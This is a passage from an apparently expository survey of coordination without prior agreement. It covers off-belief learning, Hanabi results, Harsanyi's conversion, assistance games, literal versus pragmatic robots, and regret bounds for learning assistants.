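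Urn learners ignore failure, much like the forgiving learners that did so well in the climbing game, but here a little punishment for failure helps. When Barrett's players added a ball after each success and removed one after each failure, the share of four-state runs that succeeded rose from 78% to 99%. With eight states, the same rule did worse than no punishment, and players did best when they added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure.

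### Why a planner finds it hard too

A designer who writes both players' policies can choose the code, and in Lewis's game any perfect code will do. In a longer game, finding the best pair of policies may take too much computation to be practical. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Even writing down a policy can take exponentially long, because it must specify an action for every possible history. Because the problem is NEXP-complete, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

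The problem is much easier with one agent. If the agent sees the full state, the best policy takes polynomial time to compute. If it sees only part of the state, it can condense its history into a belief, a probability for each possible state, and plan from that belief. With two agents, a belief about the state isn't enough, because each agent also has to consider what the other has seen. What an agent can learn about this from its partner's actions depends on the partner's policy.

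Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed the common-information method, which turns the problem back into a single-agent one by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players know.

1. Split each player's information into a common part, which both have, and a private part.
2. At each step, the coordinator uses the common part to give each player a prescription, a function from private information to actions. In the two-state signalling game, one prescription for the sender is "A in state 1, B in state 2".
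3. Each player looks up its own private information in its prescription and acts.
4. The coordinator observes whatever becomes common knowledge, such as the signal, and updates its belief about the state and the players' private information.

The coordinator is a single agent with a partial view, so the usual methods for such agents apply, with prescriptions in place of actions. This approach doesn't exclude any joint policy, because each one corresponds to some way of issuing prescriptions. The coordinator doesn't have to exist, since each player knows the common information and can do the coordinator's calculation itself.

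The drawback is that the number of prescriptions grows quickly. A sender with n states and n signals has nⁿ of them, which is 4 when n is 2 and about 16.8 million when n is 8. The method therefore works best when the players have little private information at any one time.

Step 4 also shows why codes are arbitrary. If the coordinator had prescribed "A in state 1, B in state 2", it infers state 1 from signal A. If it had prescribed the reverse, it infers state 2, and if it had prescribed A in both states, it infers nothing. The meaning of a signal and the best policy therefore depend on each other. Two players who each simulate the coordinator still have to break the tie between equally good codes in the same way.

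### The cat, the dog and the light

Strangers playing Lewis's game have no alternative to a code, but they do in a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). The cat-and-dog game in which high-entropy agents sometimes failed is a version of this game. A wall hides the animal from Bob, and Alice has four options. Turning a light on or leaving it off subtracts nothing from the payoff, opening the wall subtracts 5, and bailing out ends the game with a payoff of 1. Unless Alice bails out, Bob sees what she did and then either guesses the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5.

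| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice signals with the light, and Bob uses the same code | 10 |
| Alice opens the wall, and Bob names what he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Alice bails out | 1 |
| Alice uses the light, and Bob bails out | 0.5 |
| Alice signals with the light, and each picks a code at random | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 |

There are two codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog". Suppose Bob reads "on" as cat and "off" as dog. When Alice sees a cat, turning the light on brings 10, leaving it off brings −10, opening the wall brings 5 and bailing out brings 1, so she follows the code. Bob then gets 10 by following it too, −10 by guessing the other animal and 0.5 by bailing out. Neither player gains by deviating from this code, and the same argument works for the other one.

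Opening the wall is also part of an equilibrium. If Bob can learn nothing from Alice's use of the light, guessing earns him 0 on average, so he prefers to bail out for 0.5. Alice then gets 5 from opening the wall, compared with 1 from bailing out and 0.5 from using the light.

If Bob shares Alice's code with probability p and always guesses, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is more than the 5 they would get by opening the wall only if p is above ¾. Two strangers with no reason to favour either code have p = ½, so they should open the wall, as agents trained with other-play would. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that many language models signal anyway. Agents trained by self-play also signal, because each has trained only with a partner who shares its code. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten self-play runs,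 about half of the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10.

### Off-belief learning

Opening the wall works with any sensible partner because it lets Bob see the animal. Hu and colleagues call such information grounded, meaning that it follows from the rules and a player's observations, without assumptions about why the partner acted as it did. Their method, off-belief learning, searches for the best way to play using only grounded information, then adds conventions in controlled steps.

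It starts from a fixed base policy π₀, usually one that picks actions at random, and produces a new policy π₁. At each decision, a player

1. works out how likely each hidden state would be if π₀ had chosen all past actions;
2. values each available action a by its expected return Q(a), assuming that π₁ will choose all later actions, for both players;
3. chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where the temperature T is usually small.

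The players know that the belief in the first step is false, which gives the method its name. In the cat-and-dog game, an Alice who acts at random turns the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it and bails out for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he names it and gets 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so turning on the light is worth 0.5 to her, bailing out is worth 1 and opening the wall is worth 5. She therefore opens the wall. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents from separate runs all learned to open the wall.

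Level-k reasoning also starts from a random player, but it leads Alice to a different choice. A level-1 Alice assumes Bob's next move will be random too. His three options then average 0.17, even if he can see the animal, so opening the wall is worth −4.83 and she bails out. Off-belief learning treats only the partner's past moves as random, so it can find plans in which one player gives up reward to reveal something and relies on the other to use it.

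In self-play, what Bob should infer from the light depends on Alice's policy, and what Alice should do depends on Bob's inference. Interpreting the past according to π₀ removes this circularity and makes the result unique. At the last decision of the game, an action's value depends only on the payoffs and on beliefs computed from π₀, so the formula in step 3 gives exactly one set of probabilities. Those probabilities are then used to calculate the ones for the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the start. The temperature matters because it gives equally good actions equal probability, whereas a learner that always took the best action would need a way to break ties. Hu and colleagues proved that for any positive T and any π₀ there is only one π₁, so agents that compute it separately are fully compatible.

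The entropy bonus must exceed a threshold to lead to a single policy, but T can be as small as the designer likes. Alice would therefore still open the wall if doing so subtracted 8 instead of 5, whereas the high-entropy agents bailed out.

The new policy's expected payoff is also at most tT/e below that of the old policy, π₀, where t is the maximum number of moves and e ≈ 2.718. For two moves and T = 0.1, the shortfall is at most about 0.07.

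A designer can repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new base policy to get a level-2 policy, then repeat it again to get a level-3 policy, and so on. A level-2 player interprets its partner's past actions as those of a competent level-1 player. For instance, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, a level-2 player infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Each level adds one step of inference, and since every designer starts from the same π₀, they should all derive the same conventions. If the sequence stops changing, the resulting policy is an equilibrium, up to the same small error tT/e. The policy at any single level may not be an equilibrium, because a player might do better by inferring more from its partner's actions.

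In practice, separate runs can diverge at higher levels, as Hu and colleagues' runs began to do in the cat-and-dog game. Some situations come up so rarely that the agents estimate them badly, and each new level amplifies the errors of the one before.

Players who use the method forgo whatever they could have gained from an arbitrary code. In the cat-and-dog game, this is 5 of a possible 10. In a smaller example from Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), two strangers win $5 if Bob guesses the colour of Alice's card, which she can reveal for $1. A shared code is worth $5 and revealing the card is worth $4, so the loss is only $1. Players who use the method also cannot benefit from conventions that form during play. Hayler and colleagues object that if Alice and Bob played many rounds and a code gradually became clear, Bob would still treat her signals as random.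 Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other within a game and that their method does not capture this.

The method also doesn't help when players move at the same time. If each player pulls one of two identical levers once, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and the method reduces to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player, who then assumes that it was random. This makes the solution unique, but not necessarily good. Suppose there are ten levers, and a lever pays only if both players choose it. Nine pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Against a random first pull, each of the nine has an expected payoff of 0.1 and the other lever 0.09, so the second player picks one of the nine at random. The first player foresees this and does the same, and they average 0.11, whereas other-play would earn 0.9. Muglich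 and colleagues also count the lever game among the cases where methods of this kind fail.

### Hanabi

The main test of these ideas is Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards, facing outwards, so that only the partner can see them. Together they try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

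- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit;
- discard a card, which recovers one of the team's eight hint tokens;
- spend a token on a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out all of the partner's cards that have it.

The score is the number of cards played successfully, up to 25, but it drops to zero if the team loses all three lives.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark for AI. It contrasts Hanabi with signalling games because Hanabi has no separate channel for messages. Every hint, play or discard affects the game and may also tell the partner something. If Alice tells Bob that a card is green, the card's colour is the grounded information. If they have a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is playable, Bob also learns that he can play it. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge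 and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, use a formal logic to analyse positions of this kind. Bob can get the extra information only if he knows Alice's strategy, and in one position Alice can act safely only if she also knows that he knows it.

Computing exact beliefs is infeasible in a game as large as Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games played by π₀ to guess a player's own cards from what the player had seen. Each time an agent moved during training, the program dealt it a new imaginary hand from this network and worked out the partner's reply in the imaginary game. The agent learned from the rewards in the imaginary game, so it could not pick up any hidden meaning in its partner's earlier moves. The real game continued in parallel, which kept the training focused on positions that competent players reach but random players seldom would.

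The table gives their average scores over five training runs per method. The other-play agents also had the extra task of predicting cards.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
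| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 is a good estimate of how far a pair can get in Hanabi without conventions, which is surprisingly far. Level-1 agents knew for certain both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28%, and those that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. Level 4 scores 3.2 points more than level 1, and one extra step of inference provides 2.5 of those points. So most of what conventions add in Hanabi comes from assuming that a partner's hints are useful, which strangers can do without prior agreement. In the cat-and-dog game, by contrast, a level-1 Alice has no more reason to turn the light on for a cat than for a dog, so higher levels should find no meaning in it either.

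Later agents have raised the cross-play score a little further. In Forkel and colleagues' own implementation, off-belief learning reached 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play at level 6. Their high-entropy agents scored slightly higher in cross-play, at 24.46, when they used the same type of network. Training them took more than 40 hours per run on a single processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning. No pair can average 25 because some deals make a perfect score impossible, so there is little room for improvement on this measure. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes R3D2, an agent that scores about as well in cross-play as in self-play, even though it trained by ordinary self-play.

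High-entropy agents start without a grounded policy, but they do at least as well in Hanabi as agents that build their conventions level by level. A high cross-play score therefore shows only that separate runs arrive at compatible conventions, not that the agents avoid conventions.

These cross-play scores come from pairing agents trained with different seeds of one program. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut for other-play but not for off-belief learning. Off-belief learning's guarantee assumes that all designers use the same π₀ and the same beliefs. Two teams that built their belief networks differently would start with slightly different interpretations of past play, and the errors could grow with each level.

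## When only one player knows the rules

Hanabi players know the rules of their game but can't see their own cards. A robot helping someone cook, by contrast, may not know which dish the person wants, so it doesn't know what counts as success. The robot and the person still share a payoff, because both do well only if they make the right dish, but only the person knows what that payoff is.

### Turning unknown rules into a hidden state

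Harsanyi's conversion of unknown rules into a hidden state, which he published in 1967, takes four steps when only player 1 knows the rules.

1. List all the rules that the players consider possible. Call the list Θ and each entry θ.
2. Let nature, a player with no interests of its own, move first and draw θ from a probability distribution P that both players know.
3. Show θ to player 1 but not to player 2. Harsanyi called a player's private information at this point the player's type.
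4. Judge each pair of policies by its expected payoff, Σ P(θ) u(π₁, π₂; θ), where player 1's actions may depend on θ and player 2's may depend only on what player 2 has seen.

The result is a common-payoff game, so the best pair of policies is still an equilibrium, though there may also be worse equilibria. In the earlier game where only one of two levers pays, Θ has two entries, "A pays" and "B pays", each with probability ½. The same scheme covers rules that allow different actions, if a forbidden action has no effect.

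The conversion works only if the true rules are among those player 2 considers possible. Player 2 learns by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that player 1 would have acted as they did under θ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A prior of zero therefore stays at zero. If only a third lever pays and player 2 has never considered this possibility, player 2 will not come to believe it, however many times player 1 pulls that lever.

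The players must also share the prior P. Suppose player 1 initially thinks that A pays with probability 0.3, while player 2 thinks 0.7. They receive the same payoff in every outcome, but they disagree about whether "both always pull A" is better than "both always pull B". They then have no single expected payoff to maximise, so the proof that the best joint plan is an equilibrium no longer applies.

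Player 1's own prior stops mattering once player 1 has seen θ. But player 1 still needs to know player 2's prior, because what player 2 concludes from an action can depend on that prior.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this construction to model a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually that of an expert who ignores the observer. In their version, now better known as an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is trying to learn. The game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor, as in a Dec-POMDP, but here both players see the state. The other parts are

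- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, of which only the human sees the true one, θ;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players;
- P₀, the distribution of the starting state and θ, which both players know.

The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can learn about θ only from what the human does. The definition doesn't mention teaching or learning, but because both players receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

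An assistance game is an unusually manageable Dec-POMDP because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. In the common-information method, an imaginary coordinator gives each player a prescription for using its private information. For an assistance game, the coordinator faces a single-agent problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depend only on those and θ itself.

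The coordinator still chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations at each step, because a prescription for the human names an action for every possible goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give the example of a human who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, each player prepares one of three ingredients or nothing. With two recipes there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations, and with ten there are about 4.2 million.

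Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by using the fact that the human has all the information. Suppose a planner is evaluating a plan σ for the robot, which specifies an action aᴿ now and a further plan σₐ for each action a that the human might take. The human can predict how the robot will respond to each action, so the planner can work out the human's best action for each goal directly:

V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s, a, aᴿ, s′) V(σₐ; s′, θ), summed over next states s′

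The planner works backwards from the last step without listing prescriptions. It considers only the robot's four actions at each step, whether there are two recipes or ten. Malik and colleagues proved that this method still finds an optimal policy, and in their experiments it sped up exact planning by several orders of magnitude. The method also allows for imperfect humans, because the planner can replace the maximum with any rule that bases the human's choice on these values, such as the log-linear formula.

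Both methods compute a pair of policies, but a designer can install only the robot's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice among several optimal pairs to future work.

### Actions that earn and inform

The human's actions in an assistance game are signals, but unlike the signals in Lewis's signalling game, they usually also affect the payoff directly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats this double role as the core of the problem.

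Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this case with a human who values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly ½. A robot that expects this responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, to two staples with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, but making two staples would give a total payoff of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9, while making one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items to get a better response from the robot. The same calculation shows that the human should make one of each whenever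 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's responses are still its best ones when the human plays this way, so the two strategies are in equilibrium.

Other codes are possible. The swapped code in the table exchanges the meanings of two of the human's actions. The last row gives the average payoff when both players use the same code and the human chooses the best action for each θ.

| Human makes | Robot's response, original code | Robot's response, swapped code |
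|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 90 staples |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 50 of each |
| **Average payoff** | 69.3 | 69.0 |

The swapped code is also an equilibrium. Players score slightly lower with it, because a human who loves paperclips has to make a staple to get more paperclips. But if one player uses the original code and the other the swapped one, they average only about 60, so a pair already using the swapped code has good reason to keep it.

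The robot cannot ignore the human completely in any equilibrium of this game. If it did, the human would make their favourite item, and the robot would do better by using what it learned from that choice.

Other assistance games have codes that are exactly equally good. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a person who uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a notepad with a marker beside it. Pushing the joystick straight at the notepad is ambiguous, because the robot could take "up" to mean the notepad and "down" the marker, or the reverse. The robot knows which code it uses, but it has to learn the task from a human who doesn't know the code.

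Jonnavittula and Losey's robot teaches people its code for joystick signals while it helps them. It guesses which task the person most likely wants, then moves the arm in the direction that would have been the clearest joystick signal for that task, as long as this doesn't set the task back by more than a fixed amount. In their user study, people spent less time controlling the arm than when they had to discover the code themselves or read instructions.

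### How much information actions can carry

The human in the paperclip game gives up very little to inform the robot. The human may have to give up much more if the robot needs new information in every round, even if the two have agreed on the best possible code.

*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) studies a game in which Alice knows a whole sequence of fair coin tosses in advance but Bob doesn't. In each round, both name heads or tails at the same time, and they score 1 if both are right. They then see the toss and each other's choices. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the game starts, Alice can inform Bob only through her choices. If they don't communicate, Bob has to guess and is right half the time, so they average 0.5 points per round.

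Alice can do better by using the rounds in which Bob will be wrong anyway. Suppose they divide the tosses into blocks of three, and Bob names the same side throughout a block. Alice wants him to name whichever side comes up more often.

- With probability ¾ the three tosses are not all the same, so Bob is wrong once. Alice's choice in that round cannot affect the score, so she uses it to tell Bob which side to name in the next block. They score 2.
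- With probability ¼ all three tosses are the same. Alice then has to use the last round for her message, which is also the correct answer half the time. They score 2.5 on average.

The average is (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 2.5)/3 ≈ 0.71 per round.

To find the best possible average, let X be the toss in a typical round, A Alice's choice and B Bob's choice. Write H for entropy, now in bits (logarithms to base 2), and H(X | B) for the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows B. Bob's choice then contains I(X; B) = H(X) − H(X | B) bits of information about the toss. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) derives a limit on this quantity in four steps.

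1. The n tosses together have entropy nH(X). Alice's choices follow from the tosses, so including them adds no uncertainty, and the combined sequence of tosses and choices also has entropy nH(X).
2. This total is the sum, over the rounds, of the uncertainty about that round's toss and Alice's choice, given everything that happened before.
3. Bob's choice depends only on what happened before, so the uncertainty in each round cannot exceed the uncertainty for someone who knows only Bob's choice. Averaging over rounds gives H(X) ≤ H(X, A | B).
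4. The right-hand side equals H(X | B) + H(A | X, B). Subtracting H(X | B) from both sides gives

I(X; B) ≤ H(A | X, B).

Bob can therefore use no more information about the tosses than Alice can encode in her choices. If Alice always named the correct side, the tosses would fully determine her choices, and the right-hand side would be zero.

For the matching game, let p be the long-run share of rounds in which both are right. A fair toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Given Bob's choice, there are four combinations of toss and Alice's choice, and only one of them scores. The uncertainty H(X, A | B) is greatest when the other three are equally likely, so step 3 gives

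1 ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3.

The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.811. At this limit, Alice deliberately names the wrong side in about 13% of rounds. In half of those, Bob is wrong too, so her wrong choice doesn't affect the score. Each of her choices gives Bob about 0.45 bits to use later. The pair can get as close to the limit as they like by dividing the game into long blocks and using Alice's choices in one block to tell Bob what to do in the next. Cuff and Zhao proved that the limit is the same even if Bob never sees the past tosses.

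*Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) extended the analysis to general payoffs. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* (Wittur, 2018) summarises its two main theorems, which together state that a pair of strategies can achieve a long-run pattern of play if and only if the pattern satisfies the information constraint. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) adds that the best payoff equals what the informed player could achieve with direct messages under the same constraint.

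The limit matters most when the human's goal keeps changing. If nature draws θ once from eight equally likely goals, the human has to convey only three bits in total, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The limit also assumes that the players have already agreed on a code, but a person and an unfamiliar robot have not.

### A robot that takes actions literally

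Without an agreement, the players can choose a code by starting from how the human would act if the robot weren't there. A *literal* human acts this way, and a literal robot assumes that the human does. A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly to teach a literal robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls a robot that expects such teaching *pragmatic*.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how literal interpretation can fail in a game with toy blocks. A human and a robot have already stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, the human first. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or an L shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the payoff and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

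| Human's block, robot's block | Payoff if the goal is wide | Payoff if the goal is L |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it always places a block at the side. One who wants the L can start with either block, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot sees a block at the side, its new probability for the wide shape is

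b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is the highest value that a literal robot can reach after one action. If the robot also allows for the human's mistakes, the probability is lower. With b = 0.2, it rises only to ⅓. The robot places its own block at the side only if the probability is at least ½, which requires b to be at least ⅓.

Below that prior, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it. If they place a block at the side, the robot puts one on top. If they place one on top, the robot is certain they want the L and puts its block at the side. Either way, the result is an L, so the robot is not *corrigible*, in the sense that the human cannot correct its mistaken belief in time.

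The same ceiling appears whenever all the actions that suit one goal also suit another. Suppose k actions look equally good to a literal human with the first goal, and those k are among m actions that look equally good to one with the second. The robot's probability for the first goal can then rise from its prior, b, to at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). When k = m, it stays at b.

### One round of replies

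For b below ⅓, the literal human and literal robot are in equilibrium. The robot is making its best reply, and the human can't gain by acting differently because, whatever they do, the payoff is 0 if they want the wide shape and 2 if they want the L. With b = 0.2, the pair averages 1.6, while an informed team would always get 2.

To get out of this equilibrium, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the human expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes, with probabilities given by the log-linear formula. The table shows the human's expected payoffs when b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the robot.

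| Human's goal | Places a block at the side | Places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The robot's mistakes break the tie. The robot is certain about the L after a block on top and seldom picks the wrong reply, but it is less certain after a block at the side and makes more mistakes. A human who wants the L therefore prefers to start on top, while one who wants the wide shape still starts at the side.

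A pragmatic robot that knows this can infer the goal from a single action. If a block goes at the side, the robot adds another at the side, which completes the wide shape. If a block goes on top, the robot adds one at the side, which completes the L. The team now gets 2 for either goal, the most any team could get, so the new pair of policies is both an equilibrium and optimal.

Literal behaviour is a focal point here. Both players can work out how a human would act alone, and by reasoning from there they arrive at the same code. Off-belief learning also starts from a base policy that all designers share, but that policy is usually random.

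The pragmatic robot doesn't need its new information in this example, because it places its block at the side in both cases. A robot that always placed its block there without watching the human would score just as well, since the human's block then determines which shape they get.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of replies is enough in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions:

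- each goal has its own set of best teaching actions, with no overlap between goals;
- using these actions costs nothing, so the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. Many assistance games fail them. The paperclip game has infinitely many possible values of θ but only three human actions, and teaching sometimes slightly reduces the human's reward. Lewis's signalling game also fails, because a literal human has no reason in any state to prefer one signal over another. The literal robot then learns nothing from the signals, and the teaching human has no reason to prefer one either. So literal behaviour can select a code only if that behaviour already differs between goals.

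The method also assumes that the human notices very small differences. With b = 0.2 and β = 10, the literal robot rarely makes mistakes, and a human who wants the L gains only about 0.0025 by starting on top. A perfectly rational human would still start on top every time, but a real person may well not do so.

### When the human is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ the pedagogic human and R₁ the pragmatic robot, and let U be the expected payoff. They proved that in any common-payoff game

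U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best reply to H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. Expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is therefore at least as bad as overlooking teaching from someone who is.

Their illustration has the same structure as the block game. A robot watches a person walk and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed, so a literal person who may use the grass takes the pavement half the time. A pedagogic person who may use the grass always walks on it to show that it is allowed. If a literal person who may use the grass takes the pavement, a pragmatic robot wrongly concludes that the grass is off limits.

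The ranking also holds in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own game. With b = 0.2, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of its users are teaching. For other priors b below ⅓, the required share is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 98% when b = 0.01. When b is above ⅓, both robots always place their block at the side, so they do equally well.

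Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or lose them 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward function slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, although that difference was not statistically significant.

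One reason is that not everyone taught as the model predicted. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

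A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better, but using it didn't improve the robot's inferences. They also constructed an example in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability another does, yet is worse at inferring the hidden goals. The better predictor is more accurate on actions that already identify the goal, but less accurate on the one ambiguous action.

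Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of the human is wrong. This is true in the block game. With a prior below ⅓, the literal robot builds an L whatever the human does, while the pragmatic robot lets the human get either shape. The literal robot's average with literal humans is higher only because of the humans who want the L, and those who want the wide shape never get it. A designer may therefore prefer the literal robot for its average, but has a reason to choose the pragmatic one if every user should be able to correct the robot.

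This control is useful only if people find out how the robot interprets their actions. A literal human who wants the L and gets the wide shape could learn to start on top next time, and would lose nothing by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to adapt like this. In their simulations with 500 random reward functions, a literal robot made better decisions after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. But Milli and Dragan's participants never saw a robot respond to them, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so neither study shows how quickly real people would adapt.

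## Learning to help without seeing the payoffs

A pragmatic robot needs a model of how people teach, and it can do worse than a literal robot if that model is wrong. A robot that works with the same person many times could instead learn from experience what that person's actions mean. But the person may be adjusting to the robot at the same time, so each is trying to learn something that the other keeps changing.

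### A repeated game with one informed player

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this problem in an assistance game that lasts T rounds. Nature fixes a sequence of goals θ₁, …, θ_T before play begins. In each round t,

1. the human sees the goal θₜ and chooses an action;
2. the assistant sees the human's action, but not the goal, and chooses its own action;
3. both receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the two actions and the goal.

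Unlike the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the assistant sees the reward it receives. It still can't tell what its other actions would have earned, because that depends on the goal. The human can work this out because they know the goal and the payoff function.

To measure success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair with the best fixed policies in hindsight. A human policy maps goals to human actions, and an assistant policy maps human actions to assistant actions. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, the assistance regret is

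α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

If this grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least α times that of the best pair.

Suppose a person wants one of six items each day, each equally often, and can only press button A or button B. A robot then brings one of three trays, and the pair scores 1 if the tray holds the item the person wants.

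| Tray | Items |
|---|---|
| Left | 1, 2, 3 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Right | 4, 5, 6 |

The best plan is to press A for items 1 to 3 and B for items 4 to 6, with the robot bringing the left tray for A and the right tray for B. This scores 1 every day. But if the person starts by pressing buttons at random, the middle tray is correct two thirds of the time and the other two trays only half the time, so the robot learns to bring the middle tray for both buttons. This is a babbling equilibrium, like those in Lewis's signalling game.

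The pair can also get stuck at an equilibrium that scores 5/6, which is closer to the best plan. Suppose the robot brings the middle tray for A and the right tray for B, and the person presses B only for item 6. The middle tray is the robot's best reply to A, since it holds four of the five items that A could mean. The person can't do better either, because item 1 is on neither tray.

### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

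With N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. The tray game has 2⁶ × 3² = 576 pairs. A game with 20 goals, five buttons and ten trays has about 9.5 × 10¹⁸. A planner can work out the human's policy directly, as in Malik and colleagues' method. That leaves nine assistant policies in the tray game and 100,000 in the larger game, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of buttons.

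Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by using diminishing returns. They treat an assistant policy as a set of pairs, such as "A, left tray". The set's value for each goal is the best reward that any of its pairs can bring. A pair adds less when the set already contains others. For example, the right tray provides three items on its own, but only one new item if the middle tray is already in use. Functions with this property are called submodular, and known algorithms can maximise them approximately without checking every set.

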